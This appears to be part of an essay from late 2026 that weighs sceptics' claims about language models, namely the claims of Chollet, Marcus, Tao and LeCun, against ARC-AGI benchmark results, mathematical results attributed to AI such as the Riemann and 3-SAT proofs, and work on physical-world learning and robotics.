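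Chollet and his colleagues took o3's success as evidence that progress had required more than scaling up the old approach. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, credits o1 and o3 with the first "non-zero fluid intelligence" in systems based on language models. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. It adds that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning. Chollet's description of language models as stores of methods therefore still fits models that answer without reasoning, which is the kind he was describing.

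### Harder puzzles and a suspicious colour

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example, you have to notice that a set of coloured rectangles, each with a different number of holes, is a key. You then give every other shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

The public version of o3 scored 3%, and Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise. By December 2025 ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026.

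On average, people succeeded in 75% of their attempts at each puzzle in this test, although summaries often give the impression that they get 100%. Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle if at least two people solved it, out of up to ten who tried. The model's score of 95.8% is well above the human average, but the people were seeing such puzzles for the first time and the model may not have been.

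The foundation suspects that it was not. It gave Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's written reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. The foundation inferred that Gemini's training had included a good deal of ARC data. It also described how a developer could go further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. This would be buying skill in Chollet's sense. The colours show that Gemini had learned the format, but not how much of its score depended on that.

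Solving ARC puzzles has become much cheaper. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the foundation's annual contest in December 2026, and that the winner scored 91.25%. Contestants' programs run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard by running an openly available language model on four graphics chips for 12 hours. Two years earlier, a similar score on the easier ARC-AGI-1 had cost about $20,000 per puzzle.

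In 2024 Chollet argued that language models would be able to solve ARC if they could put together new programs, "however simple". They now do this in Frieder's system. Several copies of the model each write and test a program for the puzzle they are given, and another step inspects and revises the results. However, Frieder built the system around the model specifically for this contest.

### Games without instructions

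ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning, so it has to find out by trying things. To make preparation harder, the foundation kept most of the games secret and made them different from the 25 it published.

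The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a good human player needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model earns (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it earns 1%. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.5%. A player could get that score by matching the human standard on the first level of about four of the 55 test games and finishing nothing else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

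| Test | Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 76% | About $200 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 88% | About $20,000 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | Public version, medium effort |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | Best listed score |
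| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | No tools |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Adapted harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Adapted harness |

A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. In the standard harness, between moves, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder explains that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The 70.3% for GPT-6.2 is an ARC Prize figure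 that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates this difference. The adapted harness gives Astra a better memory but no information about any game, and human players can also remember what they were just thinking. Some other harnesses do contain human solutions. The foundation found that one built by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, because its designers had worked from a few sample games. The standard score is still better for comparing models from different companies.

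ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model worked out the rules of each game and recorded them in its own compact notation, which it used to track objects and plan moves. With the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even on games that AI could finish, and acknowledged that this had not happened. People were still far cheaper. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they completed.

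Other models do far worse on the games, even when they are good at the puzzles. In the foundation's table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, from October 2026, scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% and 2.6%. Differences in harness may explain part of the gap, but skill at inferring rules from grids doesn't seem to transfer to discovering the rules of a game, which is the kind of failure Chollet described.

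### Whether the goalposts moved

Each time models have mastered an ARC test, a harder one has been ready. Critics of sceptics call this the "AI effect", the tendency to decide, once a machine can do a task, that the task never required intelligence. Chollet answered this charge in 2019 by arguing that skill at a single task had never been good evidence of intelligence in a machine, and that only a test of learning across many new tasks could provide such evidence.

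The dates support him. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT and three years before o3's success on ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder reported that he was preparing ARC-AGI-3 for 2026 while GPT-4.5 was still scoring 0% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived. It planned these tests in advance and has acknowledged when models succeeded.

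The foundation says less about when the testing would end. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no score on a fixed set of games could show that a system has this ability. The foundation is also considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A model's failure on the first three tests was informative because ordinary people could do them. Most people can do neither of these new things, so failing at them would not show that a model falls short of human intelligence.

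Enthusiasts have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same scores. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but no proof of AGI. He said the key question was how robust the new ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Chollet's 2019 argument gives another reason for caution, because developers can produce success even on a test of learning by training on enough similar tests. ARC Prize did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on games resembling ARC-AGI-3.

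That possibility makes the claim about transfer the hardest of the three to judge. It was largely right about the models of early 2024 but is now outdated. If it means that language models can never adapt to unfamiliar tasks, it has been refuted, unless the secret games turn out to resemble Astra's training much more closely than their designers intended. Chollet's narrower claim, that making models larger would not produce this ability without some way of adapting at test time, has not been refuted. Neither has the foundation's observation that reasoning models do best where they have plenty of background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. The physics calculations had both, but much professional work has no such check.

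## The claim that they cannot find anything new

GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations were unpublished, but people had already worked out the answers, so they were not discoveries. The main argument that language models couldn't make discoveries was that they interpolate, which means estimating an unknown case from known cases on either side of it. You can estimate a girl's height at five quite well from her heights at four and six, but the same method won't tell you how tall she will be at thirty. In his 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus described deep learning as good at interpolating but prone to stumble on anything new. Chollet's description of a model as a store of methods suggests the same limit, since such a model would be unable to retrieve a method that nobody had written down.

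### "Not yet" and "never"

Neither of them said that a language model would never prove a new theorem. That conclusion also requires assuming that everything new lies outside the range of known examples, and that range is hard to define for ideas. A proof that combines a technique from geometry with one from probability could count as lying between the two, and much published mathematics is like that. If every result built from known parts counts as interpolation, no theorem could refute the claim. Results can refute another version of the claim, that models cannot settle questions that experts have tried and failed to settle.

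The best-known expert opinion of the period came from Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA. In an October 2024 interview reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2024), he recalled giving ChatGPT difficult problems when it first came out and getting "pretty silly results". He had tested OpenAI's o1 the month before. He wrote that o1 could reach a correct solution with plenty of hints but "did not generate the key conceptual ideas on its own" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student".

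The comparison went viral, and Tao complained in the interview that people had misread it as a claim that o1 matched a graduate student in every way. He had also written that one or two more rounds of improvement, and tools such as proof checkers, might be enough to reach the level of a competent student. OpenAI (2024) summarised an event with him that October similarly, saying that AI was "not yet advanced enough for complex proofs". These were accurate descriptions of what models could not do yet. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao*, he considered the models "ready for primetime".

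### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The models couldn't have memorised the answers because the problems were new. But the people who set the problems already knew the solutions, and a gifted teenager could find them in a few hours, so the result was evidence of reasoning rather than discovery.

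Researchers then turned to the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (May 2026) that a model's "solution" was at first often an answer already in the literature. Scientific American judged at this stage that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems. In the same post, Gowers reported that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced PhD-level research in about an hour, "with no serious mathematical input from me".

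According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, AI solved its first fairly famous problem on 20 May. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which limited how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, as Monash Lens reported in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The conjecture said that if a polynomial formula moves the points of a space and changes every small volume by the same factor, another polynomial formula can move all the points back. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, explains that the counterexample is a formula in three dimensions.

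OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems in August. One concerns points joined by coloured lines. If you draw six points and join every pair with a red or blue line, you always get a triangle with three sides of one colour, but with five points you can avoid this. With more colours, you need more points to guarantee such a triangle. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of colours increases. Gowers, who once worked on this problem, wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

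In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and carries a $1 million prize. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working with Alpöge on a rival proof, calling the announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". A month later OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

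### An algorithm with no human input

A result about a logic problem called 3-SAT, also from October, bears more directly on the interpolation claim, because almost everything written on the subject assumed the opposite. Suppose you are planning a party and have a list of three-part conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Cal stays away". You want to know whether any guest list satisfies every condition. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ guest lists, and nobody knew a method that was fundamentally better than exponential in the worst case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, is that no such method exists.

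More exactly, it said that the hardest cases with n guests take at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero, so doubling the number of guests squares the number of steps. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. For example, if the exponent were √n, doubling the guests would raise the number of steps only to the power of about 1.41. The method also counts the guest lists that work, which is harder than finding whether one exists. The result doesn't show that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, and it isn't a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

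According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input" (14M tokens is roughly ten million words). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, also from an internal model.

People chose the question, and the paper draws on a lot of earlier work, with 92 references. But many experts had built on the hypothesis, and a system that could only blend their writing should have kept repeating that the hypothesis was probably true. This is a very clear counterexample to the testable version of the interpolation claim.

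### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a version that needs little mathematics. If each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of all the others, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to one million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error for the numbers up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is one million. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the percentage error shrinks toward zero as n increases, but they couldn't rule out errors much larger than √n.

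The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as the claim that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. In August Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to prove this. It failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a new result about the zeros. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

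By October AI had proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. This limits the error to roughly n^(7/8), or about 32 billion for the primes up to a trillion. The full hypothesis limits it to roughly a million. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalisation to a larger family of functions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's note on how they did it. Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis long ago in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, which is how many times a zero of a function is repeated at the same point. For example, a polynomial of degree 30 has at most 30 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a triple zero at each point you want to count, there are at most ten points.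 This method is hard to carry over to whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of a triple zero.

Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he steered the work towards the right counterpart in the full problem. There, he and Claude used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. They applied a long chain of these lifts to imitate multiplicity, with each lift standing in for one extra zero. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

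He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, without an ordinary paper. The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. To rule out a proof of some subtly different statement, volunteers used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the wording of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been proven never to accept a false proof.

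### Marcus's objections

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) published *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. An exceptionally talented mathematician with expertise in AI had guided Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, it could not have done the work alone. The proof ran to 250,000 pages, and he had heard of no new technique or concept in it, nor any general lesson about how to do mathematics. It also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which took contributors years to build and has no equivalent in a field such as medicine. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

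He is right about the guidance. Alpöge writes that he directed the work and that Claude did much of the later invention, and Claude's failure in August suggests that the direction mattered. But "months" may be too long. The timeline in Alpöge's note runs 41 days, from a related OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November.

The objection about length was out of date within the week. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. At Marcus's rate of 250,000 pages for 17 million lines, that would be roughly 1,100 pages. This is still long, but most of the original length evidently came from how Claude and Alpöge wrote the proof.

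It is too early to judge whether the proof contains a new concept. Alpöge described one of the two ideas in the toy problem as "new and shocking", but he is not a neutral judge, and others have barely begun to read the argument. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen intermediate statements that it doesn't prove. Tao had told an interviewer in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A link between Stepanov's method and theta lifts sounds like a connection of that kind, but specialists will have to decide how new it is.

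Marcus's reading is weak as an argument about what AI can discover, mainly because it covers only one proof. He wrote that if general intelligence had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. That is reasonable, but a month earlier a model had made a major discovery, the 3-SAT algorithm, without such guidance.

### How much the models owe to people

Some mathematicians object instead that a model working alone still uses other people's ideas. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, quotes Álvaro Lozano-Robledo's complaint that someone had to "reverse engineer" examples found by Claude to show that they exploited the work of Noam Elkies and others. Buckmaster likewise credited the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made his and Alpöge's attack on the fluid equations possible.

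In October, the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman wrote up a proof from an internal Anthropic model that refuted two standard hypotheses about the speed of algorithms. One concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Vassilevska Williams recognised the approach, which she had been recommending to her students since 2019. One of them, Shyan Akmal, had tried it on several cases without success and written notes in 2023.

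She gave those notes and two published papers to two of Anthropic's public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked them to use the approach on the key step. Both succeeded in under half an hour. Without the notes, each model failed all three attempts, and in one of them Fable wrote that it didn't think a refutation existed along that route. The difference is large, but with so few runs the test is only suggestive. She concluded that she and Akmal, who had not been using language models for research, had been about one "Claude-hour" from the result, and that the internal model could have found it only because of the field's earlier work.

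The public models' results fit what Tao had seen in o1, which could carry out an idea but needed a person to supply it. Akmal's notes, however, were untouched and apparently unpublished, so the internal model probably reached the same approach from the published literature, as Vassilevska Williams had. It is hard to see why this would count as a discovery for her but not for the model.

Cook goes further than any of them. He holds that Claude didn't solve the Jacobian conjecture, because it was a mathematician's tool, like a piece of chalk. But a language model has proposed the length of a chain of theta lifts, which chalk cannot do. Even if only people deserve credit for a discovery, that doesn't settle what the system can find.

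### Searching widely and knowing where to look

Gowers wrote his August post to work out which kinds of mathematics suit language models. He noticed that nearly all their famous results up to then were examples or counterexamples. Refuting the Jacobian conjecture requires only one formula for which it fails, whereas proving a theorem means covering every case. Models could prove difficult theorems too, but their best theorems hadn't matched their best examples.

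He doubted that models have a special gift for finding examples, because almost all research involves finding something, even if only a useful intermediate statement. He thought the explanation lay in two obvious strengths, broad knowledge of mathematics and enough speed to try many things that fail. These strengths suit methods such as trying every standard example in turn, picking an object at random, or building one piece by piece. They help less when the method requires judging partway through whether an approach is working, as in repeatedly repairing a failed guess.

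Gowers called this judgement a "nose". If a proof takes 12 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are a trillion paths to search. A mathematician who can rule out eight choices at every step has only 4,096. Gowers found this ability weak in ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, which would often report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These reductions seemed promising at first, but after five of them there was no real progress. Tao made the same criticism, telling an interviewer quoted by The Decoder that AI struggles with "knowing when it's made a wrong turn". Gowers suggested that the weakness may be partly due to published proofs leaving out the dead ends, so models trained on them get few examples of how mathematicians choose a direction.

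The Riemann proof breaks the pattern Gowers had noticed, since it proves a theorem of the highest rank. But it fits his explanation rather well, because Alpöge seems to have supplied much of the nose for what to try by choosing the toy problem and its full-sized counterpart. The 3-SAT algorithm is an example in Gowers's sense, a single method that does what people thought impossible. Claude found it without a guide, so either it had some nose of its own or 14 million tokens were enough to succeed without one.

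AI has also achieved much less in some areas of mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the Erdős problems, told Physics World that as far as he knew AI "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", the abstract study of how mathematical structures relate to one another. Idrissi (2026) finds in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that models "still need considerable supervision" in everyday research. He asks two or three other models to look for mistakes in a promising argument before reading it critically himself.

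Gowers said he would be convinced that models had the ability he thought was missing if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem. That problem asks how many points you can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three being in line. The solution far surpassed all earlier results by a method unlike anything he had considered, and other mathematicians rushed to apply it elsewhere. He was careful not to say that a model would never produce such a proof, and thought one probably would, quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* complained that others had nonetheless reported him as a sceptic.

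No result has clearly passed that test, though the Riemann proof might pass it once people understand it. Aaronson expects that to take years, since mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves. The evidence from other sciences is weaker. OpenAI's protein designs were new and worked in the laboratory, but they were not a new theory, and specialised models helped produce them.

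Some people claimed that language models can only interpolate, and so cannot discover anything. If this means that models can't settle questions that defeated experts, it has been refuted. If it means that everything they find is a recombination of human ideas, it can't be tested until someone explains which human discoveries would count as more than recombination. Tao's description of o1 is outdated, as he expected it would be. The narrower claim that no model has yet introduced a concept that changes how people think about a field still stands, but at the start of December 2026 mathematicians had had only two weeks to read the most likely exception.

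## The claim that text cannot teach them about the physical world

Text contains most of what mathematicians know about their subject, but much less of what people know about cups, doors and stairs, because everyone learns about those by using them. LeCun has argued since 2022 that no amount of text can make up for this missing knowledge. His argument could mean that language models can't answer questions about everyday physics, can't predict what a camera will see, or can't act in the world. The evidence is different in each case.

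### What people don't write down

In their 2022 essay, Browning and LeCun argued that language is good at naming separate things and the relations between them, but bad at conveying irregular shapes, moving objects or the adjustments a surfer makes on a wave. People can understand ambiguous sentences because they already share the missing knowledge. Anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens will realise that "the box was in the pen" refers to a playpen.

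This argument is about training data, since the essay also said that neural networks are very good at learning such unwritten knowledge from other sources. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus (2022) complained that he had made the point first. He had written in February 2020 that expecting reasoning and models of the world to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle".

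LeCun's best-known example was an object resting on a table. If you push the table, the object moves with it. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down, so no model could learn it from text, not even a future "GPT-5000". In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, listed this among the sceptics' failed predictions. He wrote that GPT-4 could reason about physical interactions "with ease" a year after LeCun's claim.

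LeCun was probably right that few people write down the general rule, but people often write about its consequences. Novels describe someone bumping a table and spilling the coffee, and earthquake reports mention plates sliding off shelves. A model will better predict the next word after "he bumped the table and her coffee" if it has learned that things on a table move when the table does.

GPT-4 is an imperfect test of this explanation because OpenAI also trained it on images. The original ChatGPT is a better test because it was trained only on text. *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) judged that ChatGPT was probably one of the best single sources of commonsense knowledge available. It did make mistakes, such as saying that a knife is "cut" after being used to cut something, when "dirty" would have been a better answer.

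LeCun's view was reasonable in 2022. *PIGLeT* (2021) described a system that learned what happens to household objects by interacting with them in a simulated 3D world. Its developers trained one version on text with no sentences about mugs, and it still predicted what would happen to a mug with 80% accuracy. A model that knew mugs only from text struggled with them, and the researchers suspected that text alone might not be enough.

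Some failures lasted longer. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) reported that models could describe the letter H well but had trouble folding it along its horizontal axis. One answer put the two vertical lines on top of each other, which is the result of folding along the vertical axis. The correct fold brings the top half down over the bottom half, leaving two short legs below the crossbar.

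*BrainBench*, a set of trick questions from March 2026, shows how much models had improved. On its questions about naive physics errors, GPT-4o scored 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93%. Models did worse when a question depended on a physical constraint that it didn't mention. An invented example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where the car has to come too. Models averaged 40% on such questions, ranging from 0% for GPT-4o mini to 73% for Opus 4.6. The published best and worst scores are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 answers, and small differences mean little. Much stronger models have appeared since March.

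Text-trained models have answered questions like the one about the table, so the claim that they never could is false. They still sometimes overlook an unstated physical fact, the kind of mistake we would expect from LeCun's argument. But people fall for trick questions too, and the large differences between models suggest that the weakness is shrinking.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun often supports his argument by comparing amounts of data. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says a person would need half a million years to read the text used to train a large model, while a four-year-old who has been awake for only about 16,000 hours has taken in a similar amount of data through the eyes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

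The calculation starts with the optic nerves, which have about a million fibres each. If each fibre carries about one byte per second, the two nerves together carry 2 megabytes per second. Over 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, the child receives about 115 terabytes. The training data for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, comes to 90 terabytes. Thirty trillion tokens is roughly 22 trillion words, which would indeed take about 500,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

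The rate for the optic nerve is only a rough estimate, and if it were ten times higher, the child would be far ahead. A bigger problem with the comparison is that equal numbers of bytes can contain very different amounts of information. A child who looks around a bedroom for a minute receives 120 megabytes, most of it about the same bed and wall. The same quantity of text would fill around 200 novels. LeCun's defenders can reply that repetition is useful, because a child who sees a ball roll behind a sofa and come out again many times learns that hidden objects still exist. That is a good reply, but it means the comparison should no longer be based on the number of bytes.

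Blind children are a more serious difficulty for the calculation. A child blind from birth receives none of the 115 terabytes of visual data and still learns how objects behave. LeCun says that blind children get their data through touch, but the calculation gives no comparable figure for touch. Their learning fits his view that children learn from contact with the world, though it also suggests that they need far less than 115 terabytes of data to do so.

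The comparison therefore supports the modest conclusion that text is not the only large source of data and that people learn about objects from very little text. It doesn't establish what a model can learn from text. It also applies less and less to the leading models, many of which now train on images as well. If a model trained on both approached human intelligence, that would not contradict Browning and LeCun's statement about systems trained "on language alone".

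### Predicting what a camera will see

The claim that text alone cannot teach a model to predict what a camera will see still stands, although a model that has only read text can predict some things about a video. For example, it could write a program that simulates a falling ball and work out roughly where the ball will be in each frame. But it couldn't predict how a particular tablecloth will crumple, because no description contains enough detail.

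LeCun makes the broader claim that even training on video won't teach a model much if it has to predict every pixel. After years of work on video prediction, he called the attempt to predict the next frame "a complete failure" in a 2022 interview with ZDNet, reproduced in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. In his March 2024 slides, he wrote that generative prediction works only for text and other data made of separate symbols. He was still arguing against pixel prediction at a computer vision conference in September 2026, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report on his talk.

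In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun explains why video is harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do the same for every possible next video frame. Even a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

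This is true, but the same problem arises with text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 500-token answers has about 2,500 digits. A language model never lists them all, because it picks one token at a time. Many video generators instead use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from an image step by step, so it can produce a likely frame without calculating the probability of every other one.

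LeCun's better argument is that most details of a video are impossible to predict and not worth predicting. If you film a tree on a windy day, you can't know where each leaf will be a second later, but you can be confident that the tree will still be there. He compares this to the physics of gases, where a short formula predicts the pressure without information about individual molecules.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another network predicts the next summary from the current one, and the two train together. The encoder can omit the leaves because it doesn't have to reproduce them. The main danger is "collapse", in which the encoder gives every video the same summary. The predictions are then perfect but useless, so the training has to prevent this.

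"A complete failure" no longer describes the results, because video generators have improved on them. OpenAI's Sora produced convincing clips in early 2024, and Aschenbrenner used it to illustrate how quality improved with more computing power. But a convincing clip can show impossible physics. In a 2025 test by Motamed and colleagues, several generators had to continue real videos of simple physical events. The researchers found that the models' understanding of physics was very limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. Newer generators may do better. Even accurate predictions wouldn't prove that they understand physics, because the network that predicted planetary orbits did so without learning Newton's laws.

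### Controlling a robot

A person cannot learn to surf just by reading about it, so it would be strange if a machine could. The more useful question is how much training on text helps a model once it also has a camera and some practice. Google DeepMind tested this in 2023 with RT-2, a robot controller built on a model that had learned from text and images on the web. Its developers wrote each movement of the robot's arm as a short string of numbers, so that the model could learn to predict movements the same way it predicted words.

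Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked this training on web data. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, it could choose a toy dinosaur. Text and images from the web had helped it work out what to do, but its developers found that this data had not taught it any new movements. Its physical skills were still limited to those in its robot training data.

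Later systems of this type can do much more. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running such a model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The model had also trained on data from many robots, so the result is evidence against the idea that a language model is the wrong starting point for a robot, but not against LeCun's claim about text.

LeCun's own approach also needs practice data. The Language Log post *AMI not AGI?* cites V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system, as a technical example of what he proposes. The system first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without any robot data. Its developers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video, and it could then pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were new to it. That is impressively little practice, though picking up and placing objects is much simpler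 than cleaning a kitchen.

In October 2026 LeCun told an audience in Seoul that nobody had built a robot that can do a task without being trained for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere. He said a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆* (2026) reports this in Chinese, based on a Korea Herald report. The comparison leaves out the years the teenager has already spent moving around and watching traffic, though LeCun would say that this experience is his point. The claim that text alone cannot teach a machine to act skilfully in the world still stands.

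### What LeCun claims now

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to language models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The alternative is a world model, which Brown University quotes him defining as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A robot with a good world model could use it to test several ways of lifting a full cup before moving its arm. LeCun has a financial interest in the argument through the company, but he was making it years earlier.

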